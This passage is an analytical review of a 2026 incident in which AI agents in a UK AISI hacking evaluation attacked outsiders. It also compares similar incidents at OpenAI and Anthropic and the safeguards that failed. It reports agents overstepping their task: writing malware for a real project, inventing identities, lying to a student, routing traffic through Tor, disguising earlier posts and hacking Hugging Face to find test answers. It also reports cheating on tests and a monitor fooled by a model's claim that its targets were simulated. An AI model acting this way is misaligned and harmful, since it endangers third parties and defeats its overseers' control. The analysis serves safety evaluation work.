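In its second experiment, AISI measured how common such attacks were when the model started from something other than Mythos 5's own notes. It used the same 100 simulated hacking challenges that had produced Mythos 5's 60% rate. Each challenge named an in-scope target, and the researchers recorded how far the model went, from investigating an outsider to sending the code.

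| Model | Attempts | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
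| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column makes some of the low rates less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but its reasoning was mostly about obstacles such as the difficulty of opening an account. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might have got past them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because the model ran out of space for its text in 153 of its 200 attempts.

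The newer models did worse in the experiment with the edited notes. Of the seven models the researchers compared closely, six, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 refrained. Yet Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never completed such an attack in the 100 challenges. Starting an attack and continuing one already under way seem to be quite different tests, and a model can do well on the first and badly on the second. The mismatch between the models' answers and their behaviour also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

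In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as an outlier, and the rates in the table support that description. AISI puts more weight on the fact that models from both companies have the fault to some degree. AISI's emphasis is more useful for deciding how to run the next test, because testers usually don't know in advance which new model will be the outlier.

### GPT-6 Astra

AISI ran the same challenges on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the result on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It used Petri, a tool in which a language model simulates the environment, including the response to every command, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real system. As in July, AISI had the cyber classifiers turned off and asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a hacking test.

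On the figures in the table above, each new OpenAI model behaved worse than the last, and GPT-6 Astra reached 32%.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues described a major complication with the 32% figure. In 89% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of its attempts, and every other model in under 10%. If GPT-6 Astra attacked because it had worked out that no real people were involved, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real people. AISI considered the problem serious enough to leave the model out of its main analysis of the July incident.

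AISI replies that the attacks were outside the task and the instructions, even in a simulation. Of the attempts in which GPT-6 Astra attacked, 99% included some explicit reasoning about undesirable real-world effects, compared with 40% for Mythos 5. I would not read the 32% as a forecast of real attacks, but dismissing it would be equally unwise.

### Better training or a suspected test

Both October investigations found that Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. According to Bot Mutiny, models including Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have helped, whereas AISI thinks the newer models may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested.

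A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may hold back, because attacking is the wrong answer. Believing that the target is fake probably has the opposite effect, since the model may attack more freely if it thinks nobody will get hurt. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on what the model has guessed.

AISI found that models differed widely in how often they suspected an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its attempts at the 100 challenges, but recognised the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often. Based on transcripts, the researchers think this suspicion partly explains why Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked in either experiment.

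Anthropic's case for training rests mainly on work it published in September. Biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced it further on a test kept out of the training. This is experimental evidence that training can improve the trait behind the July behaviour, but it does not show that training accounts for the fall in attacks. In an earlier Anthropic simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was cautious about applying this result to the real world.

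AISI and Anthropic also differ over where the bad reasoning came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish. Anthropic looked for this in its records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. It found examples of biased reasoning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which counts somewhat against AISI's hypothesis. Anthropic found no single root cause. AISI acknowledges that it lacks the training information needed to test its hypothesis, so on this point outsiders have only Anthropic's account of its own data.

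I think AISI has the stronger argument about the newer models, but only because it claims less. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has yet distinguished between them. To do so, researchers would need a test that a model can't tell from ordinary work, and such tests are getting harder to build as models get better at spotting them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also due to review the July transcripts.

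### The argument over "rogue"

Kahn's word also appears with *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), a news report for civil servants that ran under a line saying the models "went rogue". AISI's own term, "unsanctioned", is more neutral and means only that the agent went beyond what the test allowed.

Critics of the word "rogue" object that it leaves out the people who set up the test. Willison, a software developer who writes widely about AI, said that AISI itself had "accidentally attacked other companies". Melanie Mitchell made a similar point when she remarked that an AI system hacks when someone asks it to hack.

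Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists several theories about why AI companies, and safety advocates close to AISI, might want to prove that AI goes rogue. They might want regulation that shuts out open-source competitors, a way to escape blame when AI does harm, or publicity about how powerful the models are. Bruce Schneier, the Harvard security expert, rejected this, saying, "I do not think the frontier companies are setting these models up to fail." AISI, at least, gained little from its account, which was largely about its own mistakes.

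There is considerable evidence for the milder criticism. AISI asked for a break-in, told the agent not to give up, gave it internet access, turned off the filters and in some runs set it a task that looked impossible within the rules. The agent also seems to have had no goal of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues think its "motivations" were most likely those of finishing the assigned task.

But AISI's choices cannot explain why models behaved so differently under the same conditions. In the 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 60% of the time and Opus 5 did so 1% of the time, although both had the same instructions and neither had its cyber classifiers. The difference must lie in the models. Conditions also mattered, since inserting a single thought about harm early on cut the rate at which Mythos 5 began its attack from 83% to 13%. The July attack therefore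 had at least two causes, the model and the conditions it ran under, and removing either might well have prevented it.

AISI insists that the model was partly responsible even where it claimed to think its victims were simulated. In the summary of their October report, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure regardless of that claim. Otherwise any model could excuse any attack by claiming that the target was imaginary, and Mythos 5 had very poor grounds for its claim. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a finding by OpenAI that the mistake occurs outside tests. Its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal day-to-day traffic, which came from people doing actual work.

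Anthropic found that one of its monitors, an AI system that checks a model's reasoning afterward for dangerous conduct, would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated. A false belief that a human investigator might accept as an excuse could therefore also keep the attack from being discovered.

The word "rogue" is apt if it means an agent that breaks the limits of its task and deceives people to do so, but misleading if it suggests an escape or a secret agenda, since AISI itself had opened internet access and the agent stuck to its assigned goal. The July agents came closer to the ordinary sense of the word than those in Anthropic's four incidents, where Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. In AISI's test, one agent left instructions for others, and the agent in the myNetwork run altered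 its earlier posts to look innocent.

None of this makes AISI less responsible on Kahn's first two charges. Its job is to find out how models misbehave, so it has less reason than anyone to rely on their good behaviour. In the blog post accompanying its October report, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

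## Which safeguards were missing and what AISI changed

In July, AISI's test environment protected outsiders only as long as the models behaved. Kahn's first two charges are that AISI watched its agents too loosely and contained them too weakly. It helps to judge these charges by taking the possible protections one at a time: the sandbox, the network, the developers' filters, the agents' instructions and training, live monitoring, and the staff who respond to an alarm.

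### A sandbox with an open door

The sandbox's virtual machines kept the agents off AISI's other systems, as intended. AISI had put serious work into this kind of barrier. In March 2026 it published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes, and on 7 July it also described an exercise in which it used frontier models to search its research platform for security mistakes.

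The network had no comparable barrier. In its hacking tests, AISI had no fine-grained controls on what the agents did with their internet access, even though these are the tests where an agent with unrestricted access can do the most damage to outsiders. AISI was able to build such controls, since it wrote that it already used them in all its other evaluations.

No agent escaped, contrary to Kahn's wording. AISI had said so three weeks before his column, and nothing published since contradicts it. But AISI's denial covers only escape. In August 2025, AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explained that AISI runs a model's actions in a sandbox to limit the model's access to external systems, which include GitHub. In July, AISI kept the safeguards that protected itself but gave up much of the protection for everyone else.

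According to the correction, the fault was a decision rather than a broken barrier. In some ways that helps AISI. Its engineers did not build a faulty sandbox, the incident is not evidence that Mythos 5 can break out of one, and AISI has no new reason to doubt the containment in its other tests. The fix is also easier, because restricting a connection is simpler than stopping a model that can defeat virtual machines.

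The correction makes AISI more responsible, however, because somebody has to approve an internet connection, while a barrier can fail in a way that nobody foresaw. Kahn had asked whether AISI properly weighed the risk. AISI wrote that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Kahn is therefore right about the more important half of his second charge, although he is wrong about the escape.

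### What a test loses with the filters on

Evaluators take the filters off a model before asking it to hack something because a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is incapable of it. The model may only have lacked the right conditions. A successful attack does prove capability, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a demonstrated capability as a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least that much.

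Cyber classifiers would lower that bound because they would interrupt many of the steps that the test is meant to measure. The testers would learn how well the classifiers handle someone who doesn't try to evade them, but little about what the model can do.

AISI had made a similar argument about the cost of testing a few weeks before the incident. Agents solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a cheap test can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A company that underestimates a model in this way could release it with weaker protection than it needs.

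The argument for internet access is similar. An agent without it might fail because it can't get a tool it needs, and the testers could mistake this for a lack of skill.

But the case for a completely open connection is weaker than the case for switching off the classifiers. Testers can install common tools in advance or allow downloads from approved sources. The agent would then be unable to improvise with anything nobody thought to provide, which matters if the aim is to measure the most a model can do. Testers could measure this loss by running the same challenge with an open and a restricted connection.

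Restricting access takes care because many hacking tools are hosted on GitHub, and an agent that can download a program from the site may also be able to open an account there and write to a maintainer. In July, the controls would have had to let agents download from GitHub without letting them post there, which a simple list of permitted websites could not do. This distinction is presumably part of what AISI means by "fine-grained".

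AISI defends its settings as common practice among testers. They probably were, and AISI was not the only outside tester to have an incident that week. CyberScoop reports one on 29 July, the day after AISI's shutdown, in a hacking evaluation involving the security company Irregular and OpenAI. OpenAI then said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including requests to turn on internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. The company supplying the model can therefore act as a check on the tester, which Kahn's column leaves out. Still, common practice is a limited defence for AISI, because other governments copy the institute and it helps to set that practice.

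### Trusting the model's training

The network was open and the classifiers were off, so the agents' instructions and training were the main safeguards left to keep them away from strangers.

The instructions did little to restrain the agent. AISI published some of its prompts, which Schneier on Security credits as more than OpenAI or Anthropic did after their own incidents. In one prompt, AISI told the agent that it was carrying out a penetration test (an authorised attack meant to expose weaknesses) against three connected environments. AISI acknowledged in its technical report that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour.

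AISI had removed only the models' external filters and relied on the safeguards built into the models through alignment training. These were not "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to carry out almost any request. Kahn writes of a model with its safeguards removed, but that is true only of the external filters.

Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, citing the technical report, says that some of those internal safeguards activated and kept Mythos 5 from more extensive hacking. They did not stop it from writing malware for a real project and lying to a student about it.

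Schneier thinks better prompts would have helped only up to a point. He said the agent went well beyond its assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". That is fair for the fake identities, but in seven of the runs with the faulty prompt the agent attacked a route that its instructions had ruled out. More broadly, he argues that no prompt can list everything a sensible person would know not to do. He compares the models to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. His example is an agent in Australia whose user asked it to book an early-morning gym class. According to media reports, it hacked the gym's system and cancelled somebody else's place.

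The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published on 12 November, has since made this caution official guidance. For hacking tests in which a model's safeguards are reduced or disabled, it warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards. Although it would be unfair to judge AISI's actions in July by a document from November, the principle was not new to AISI, whose own sandboxing guidelines already recommended fitting the containment to the design of each test.

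### Three days without a live monitor

Kahn finds it unclear why AISI's evaluators were not watching in real time. AISI had given part of the answer on 4 August, when it said that it had no monitoring built to follow the evaluation as it ran and that its security team noticed the problem "through general monitoring after the fact". AISI did not explain in its public summary why the test had no live monitor.

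The unsanctioned behaviour began on Saturday 25 July, and the alarm came the following Tuesday morning. The weekend may have contributed to the delay, though AISI has not said so, and it would not explain why the delay continued through Monday. Agents can keep running over a weekend, and no single evaluator could have watched the whole myNetwork run.

Staff also could not have read everything as it came in, because the 122 runs averaged about 1,750 messages each. Live monitoring at this scale has to be largely automatic, with people called in when something looks wrong.

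AISI was unusually well placed to know this because it studies such systems. In December 2025 it published a paper on monitoring AI coding agents for sabotage. On 23 July 2026, two days before the incident began, it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier AI companies use internally. Yet it had no monitor of its own on this evaluation, which makes Kahn's first charge harder to answer than he seems to realise.

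The agent got round some of GitHub's restrictions by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from by passing it through a series of other computers. This eventually exposed the agent when AISI's general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. Risky Bulletin points out that this was odd because the agents already had a legitimate connection.

So it was the agent's disguised connections that set off the alarm. The malware, the invented engineer and the messages to developers had all left AISI's machines without triggering it. If the agent had kept to ordinary connections, AISI might have found out only when someone read the transcripts, or when GitHub or one of the targets complained. AISI can fairly say that it found the behaviour through its own procedures, but it was lucky that the agent did something those procedures could detect. The alert led staff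 to the pull request in one run, and they found the rest in the review that followed.

The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found the pull request. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Being able to stop a test quickly is part of the Australian guidance, and AISI did this well.

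The shutdown could not undo what the agents had already done outside, including the messages they had sent to developers. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove the material the agents had left there and to notify the users they had dealt with. Intervening early limits this kind of harm better than responding quickly after it has happened.

AISI thinks a live monitor would have caught the attack sooner, and that seems right given how many suspicious actions were visible in the agent's transcript. But a monitor can accept a model's false claim that nothing is real, as Anthropic's would have done with the PyPI attack. A network control avoids this weakness because it can block a connection whatever the agent believes or says about it. The two work best together, with the network control limiting what an agent can reach and the monitor looking for misuse of whatever remains.

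### The pause and the October changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Kahn's column appeared during that pause, and he may not have known about it. In its public summary of 4 August, AISI said it had stopped the related tests, but not that the riskiest ones would stay suspended until it had improved its security.

The pause lasted until the end of September. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the shutdown, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its evaluation activity. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency. AISI reported that it had made all three of the changes it had promised in August:

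- **Network access.** AISI tightened its controls on what agents can reach. Under the policy it set out in August, staff have to justify giving an agent internet access, which had previously been the default in these tests.
- **Live monitoring.** AISI introduced monitoring that follows an evaluation as it runs. In August it had described a system able to flag or block actions outside the scope of the test.
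- **Test design.** AISI reassessed how it designs evaluations and the environments around them. The plan was to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, to limit in advance what it could do if it did, and to check that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

These changes match the faults well. The network controls address the open network access, the monitoring addresses the three-day delay in detection, and the design checks address both the faulty prompt and AISI's reliance on the models' training.

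AISI also wrote that it had worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. This got less attention but may matter most, because the July failure began with an outdated judgement, and new controls can become outdated in the same way. If AISI now reviews its precautions whenever it receives a much more capable model, it will have dealt with the cause as well as this one failure.

AISI called its work so far a first phase and was resuming "most" of its evaluation activity, so some tests were still on hold. In August it had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. That audit could matter a great deal, because AISI had been giving agents internet access in hacking tests before July and might have missed an agent that never used Tor. As of 26 October, AISI's list of publications contained no results from the audit.

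Safer tests can also be less informative. The simulated internet in AISI's study of GPT-6 Astra put no outsiders at risk, but the model usually identified it as simulated. A restricted connection to the real internet falls somewhere between that kind of simulation and the open access used in July.

By December AISI was publishing new hacking results. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working on their own, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened against attack. The designers had not planted a way in. That makes the exercise more like a real attack, but it also makes it difficult to apply AISI's new check that a task is solvable, because there is no intended route to test. Safety in such a range has to come mainly from network controls and monitoring.

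Schneier thought well of the plan AISI set out in August. "This is a good group, and they're trying to think these things through," he said. Some people online had attacked AISI for allowing any internet access, particularly after the Hugging Face incident. Schneier was more forgiving. He called refusing to test such models "the stupidest thing to do", because criminals will use them anyway. He also argued that nobody can build a model that is good at defence without teaching it about attack.

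Schneier's praise for the lessons AISI drew does not settle Kahn's charges, because it does not address whether AISI should have needed those lessons or has applied them well. He admitted to being harder on the companies than on independent evaluators, and he said that everyone doing this work must understand that the models are "relentlessly proactive". AISI's open connection and missing monitor suggest that it had not fully understood this in July.

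### The missing outside review

Almost everything known about AISI's repairs comes from AISI. The NCSC is not an independent source, because it helped with the repairs and is part of the same government. The most obvious outside check is METR's planned review. In August AISI wrote that the two organisations were still settling the review's scope, and by early December METR had published no findings on AISI. Neither organisation has publicly explained the delay, and the review may still be under way.

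METR has shown that it can work faster than this. On 26 August it published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models for the experiments, worth roughly $400,000.

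In that investigation, OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit. When METR's draft reports raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, which METR thought had greatly strengthened its report. For a similar review, AISI would need to be equally open and give METR the records of all 122 runs, not only the ten it has identified as a problem.

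The other feature is a limited scope. METR studied how OpenAI's agents had behaved, but its remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and repair plans. A review of AISI on those terms would test AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions and its interpretation of the agents' reasoning. It would not establish who approved the internet connection, why nobody had reconsidered it as the models improved, or whether the controls announced in October would stop another model from acting as Mythos 5 did.

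## Whether AISI had enough warning to pause its tests

Kahn's third charge is that AISI kept running its hacking tests after the attack on Hugging Face. Kahn asks whether AISI should "perhaps have paused" until it was sure its controls were robust. The answer depends on what AISI could have known by Saturday 25 July, when its own agents first acted against outsiders. By then it knew enough to reconsider giving agents open internet access. But OpenAI had published only a preliminary account of its incident, and Anthropic had published nothing about its own.

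### What was public by 25 July

| Date in 2026 | Event | When the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | AISI publishes a study of what sandboxed agents can learn about their surroundings | April |
| May | AISI reports that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete is doubling every few months | May |
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents get onto the internet without permission | 26 August |
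| 27 June | OpenAI staff investigate an alert about the agents and let the test continue | 26 August |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents get online again and break into Hugging Face | 16 and 21 July, in outline |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models attacked Hugging Face, and AISI publishes a study of cheating | 21 July |
| 22 July | AISI replies to Kahn's email | 25 August |
| 25 July | AISI's agents take their first unsanctioned action | 4 August |
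| 28 July | AISI detects the behaviour and stops the test | 4 August |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents | 30 July |

The spokesperson told Kahn on 22 July that AISI was studying the behaviour and would keep working with OpenAI and other companies to understand AI's capabilities and improve safeguards. Kahn had asked about AISI's own tests, but the passages he quotes mention no change to them.

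Kahn writes that the GitHub incident occurred "one week later." The first unsanctioned action came three days after the email, AISI discovered it six days after the email, and public disclosure came 13 days after, so "one week" roughly fits the discovery but not the start. The earlier start helps AISI's case a little, because AISI had less time to study the OpenAI incident than Kahn implies. It also means AISI was about to run the test or already running it when it answered him.

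AISI was in contact with OpenAI, so it may have known more than the public did, but there is little evidence that it did. On 29 July, OpenAI listed the outside organisations helping with its investigation, naming METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike, but not AISI. OpenAI was also disclosing little at the time. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack (Fortune, 2026). The company promised a technical report but did not give a date.

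### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. Like AISI, OpenAI had turned off its filters to measure the most its models could do, but it had also tried to keep the agents off the internet, which AISI had not. The agents could install software only through an internal package store, which fetched packages from outside.

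The agents got out through that store by exploiting flaws its maker did not know about and making it send internet requests for them. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, the agents combined such credentials with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process the datasets it hosts, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

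The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but some had read the test's public documentation and concluded that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's internal grader did not check this, so continuing the attack did not improve their scores.

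An unreleased research model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that later misbehaved in AISI's test, played a smaller part. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

OpenAI had missed warnings of its own. After the 27 June alert, its staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package store to exchange messages, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company found that agents had gained administrator access to the store and took it offline. It fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

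That short interruption is relevant to Kahn's argument for a pause. OpenAI stopped, fixed the faults it knew about and started again, but the people leading the response had not understood that agents in separate runs were working together.

### What AISI could have learned from OpenAI's announcement

Much of this came out too late to help AISI, but OpenAI's short announcement of 21 July already covered the most important points. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and said it had run the test without its usual filters. It described the models as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", which had meant attacking another company. It also said that the incident showed a need for better monitoring during internal tests, and that it was tightening its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity".

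In the same announcement, OpenAI cited AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complex hacking operations. OpenAI added that the incident implied these abilities carried over to the real world. AISI could hardly have missed the connection to its own work.

AISI might still have drawn the wrong lesson from the announcement, which can easily be read as a report of a flawed sandbox. An evaluator who read it that way would have checked its own sandbox, and AISI's would probably have passed, since no agent tried to break out of it in July. Kahn invited the same reading by asking in his email about models breaking out. AISI could have truthfully told him that its sandbox was secure and still missed the danger.

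OpenAI's agents had to find an unknown flaw before they could reach any outsider, whereas AISI had put its own agents online. What the models did after they got out was therefore the important part of the news for AISI, and the warning was more urgent for it than for a company whose agents had no internet connection.

AISI could reply that the incident provided little evidence about Mythos 5, which took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions. OpenAI's announcement concerned a different company's models, one of them an unreleased prototype. On 21 July nobody outside Anthropic had public evidence that an Anthropic model would attack real organisations during a test. This is a fair point about the public evidence from other organisations, but AISI also had its own evidence.

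### AISI's own earlier findings

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, AISI published a study of cheating in its hacking tests. It had tested five models, which CyberScoop lists as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The models had to find flags in simulated environments, and each task had clear rules and an intended solution. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), each model made 475 runs.

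All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes shortcuts, workarounds and actions that the rules explicitly prohibited, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If that is a share of runs, it is about 67 of the 475.

AISI also found that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their reasoning. It concluded that testers would probably need "robust monitoring methods" to detect cheating. Four days later, its agents began attacking outsiders in a test that had no live monitor.

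This study weakens the defence that the warning concerned only OpenAI, since Mythos Preview belongs to the same line of Anthropic models as Mythos 5. AISI knew that models from both companies would take actions outside the scope of a hacking task, and that its agents had internet access. These facts implied that an agent might take such an action against somebody on the internet.

Still, that step is easier to take in hindsight. AISI treated cheating mainly as a measurement problem, because a model that takes a shortcut has not shown the skill being tested. Looking for a shortcut inside a simulated network is much less serious than inventing a German engineer to mislead a student. The cheating study gave AISI reason to expect rule-breaking, but not deception on that scale.

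The April study is weaker evidence. In it, AISI (2026) examined what sandboxed agents could find out about their test environment. According to a summary in AISI's blog feed, an agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of an operator. This shows that agents can learn more about their surroundings than their testers intend, but the agent did not harm anyone by working out who was testing it.

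AISI's finding from May is more directly relevant to its admission that it did not reconsider open internet access soon enough. AISI had reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, that the doubling was getting faster, and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. AISI therefore had good reason to review its precautions with every new generation of models, whether or not anything had gone wrong at OpenAI.

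### Anthropic's disclosure came too late

A warning about Mythos 5 itself would have been the most useful. Anthropic had one, but it did not disclose its incidents until 30 July, two days after AISI shut down its test.

According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, Anthropic had reviewed its past evaluations and found three cases in which its models started hacking real organisations. Obsolete connects these cases to Irregular, which had tested the models. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. One of the three cases was Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, and Anthropic later added a fourth case.

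If Anthropic had privately told AISI about the PyPI upload before 25 July, AISI would have known that the model it was testing had attacked real systems in a similar exercise. AISI mentions no such warning in its incident report. Anthropic may not have found the case by then, or may still have been checking what had happened.

The same kind of mistake also affected Meta. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the company disclosed on 6 August that a misconfigured Irregular test had let one of its models onto the internet, where the model exploited a vulnerability. An evaluation company that works for several developers can repeat one error across all of them, so evaluators need to hear about such errors quickly.

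Other incidents stayed hidden for longer. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June, more than a month before AISI's test. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister made this public on 24 September. It would be unfair to judge AISI's July decision as if it had known about all these cases.

### How the three organisations' incidents compare

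| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the agents got online | Exploited unknown flaws in a package store | A mistake left them connected | AISI gave them access |
| Main barrier before the incident | A sandbox meant to have no open internet access | A supposed lack of internet access | The models' own training |
| Most serious known result | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | A malicious package ran on 15 real systems | An attempted supply-chain attack, which failed |
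| How the organisation found out | A security alert, then comparison of evidence with Hugging Face | A review of past tests | A security alert about Tor traffic |
| Public disclosure | 21 July, two days after the alert | 30 July | 4 August, seven days after the alert |

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that these were different control failures and that treating them as the same will lead to the wrong remedies. This is good advice for the engineers. OpenAI needed a package store that agents could not use to reach the internet, and Anthropic needed someone to check that each test environment matched its description. AISI had neither fault, so copying those repairs would not have fixed its problem.

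The models' behaviour was more similar across all three organisations' tests. Agents given a difficult hacking task looked for help outside it and acted against people or systems unconnected to the exercise. AISI could have learned about this kind of behaviour from OpenAI's announcement without knowing which flaw the agents had used.

AISI detected its incident in three days, faster than OpenAI detected its own. OpenAI's agents attacked an application on another company's cloud platform on 9 July, ten days before the alert that led to their discovery. OpenAI then went public sooner than AISI did, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long.

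Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called AISI's account "refreshingly accessible and candid". He stressed that the operation was AISI's own, even though the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI therefore did not need either company's permission to stop the operation.

### What a pause would have cost

When models improve this quickly, pausing hacking tests can leave governments and companies with less warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every few months, a two-month pause can leave testers describing models that newer ones have already overtaken.

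AISI's eventual pause in its riskiest tests, which lasted about nine weeks, shows how this can happen. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in early September without giving it to AISI for testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described reports that both companies would keep further models from AISI. The timing alone does not show that the pause influenced either company, but new models kept arriving while AISI's most demanding tests were suspended.

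However, a pause need not stop all testing. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation and learned something about the new model without exposing outsiders to it, even though the model usually identified the test as a simulation.

The test AISI ran in July could also have waited. It was meant to compare two cyber ranges, and the two models used in most of the runs were already in use. Mythos 5 had been out since June, and the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* describes GPT-5.6 Sol as recently released at the time of the Hugging Face attack. A delay of a few weeks would have slowed AISI's research but would not have left either model untested before its release.

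AISI also lost the testing time anyway. If it had started its repairs on 22 July, they might have taken about as many weeks, but it would not have had to investigate an incident or apologise to strangers. This argument benefits from hindsight. On 22 July nobody knew that the test would go wrong, so AISI had to weigh a definite delay against a possible incident.

An evaluator that paused after every incident at another organisation would get little testing done. Meta's case followed within weeks, and in September OpenAI found that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. Ortutay reports that OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models. A more sensible rule would be to stop a test when an incident elsewhere involves the same model or very similar conditions. The attack on Hugging Face met both criteria, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in it during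 a hacking test with the filters off.

AISI had three full working days between OpenAI's announcement and the weekend its own agents began to misbehave. That was too little time to build a live monitor or redesign the tests, but enough to ask what the agents could reach. AISI would not have had to search for a hidden flaw, as OpenAI did, because it had opened the connection deliberately. On 28 July it showed it could stop every run within an hour.

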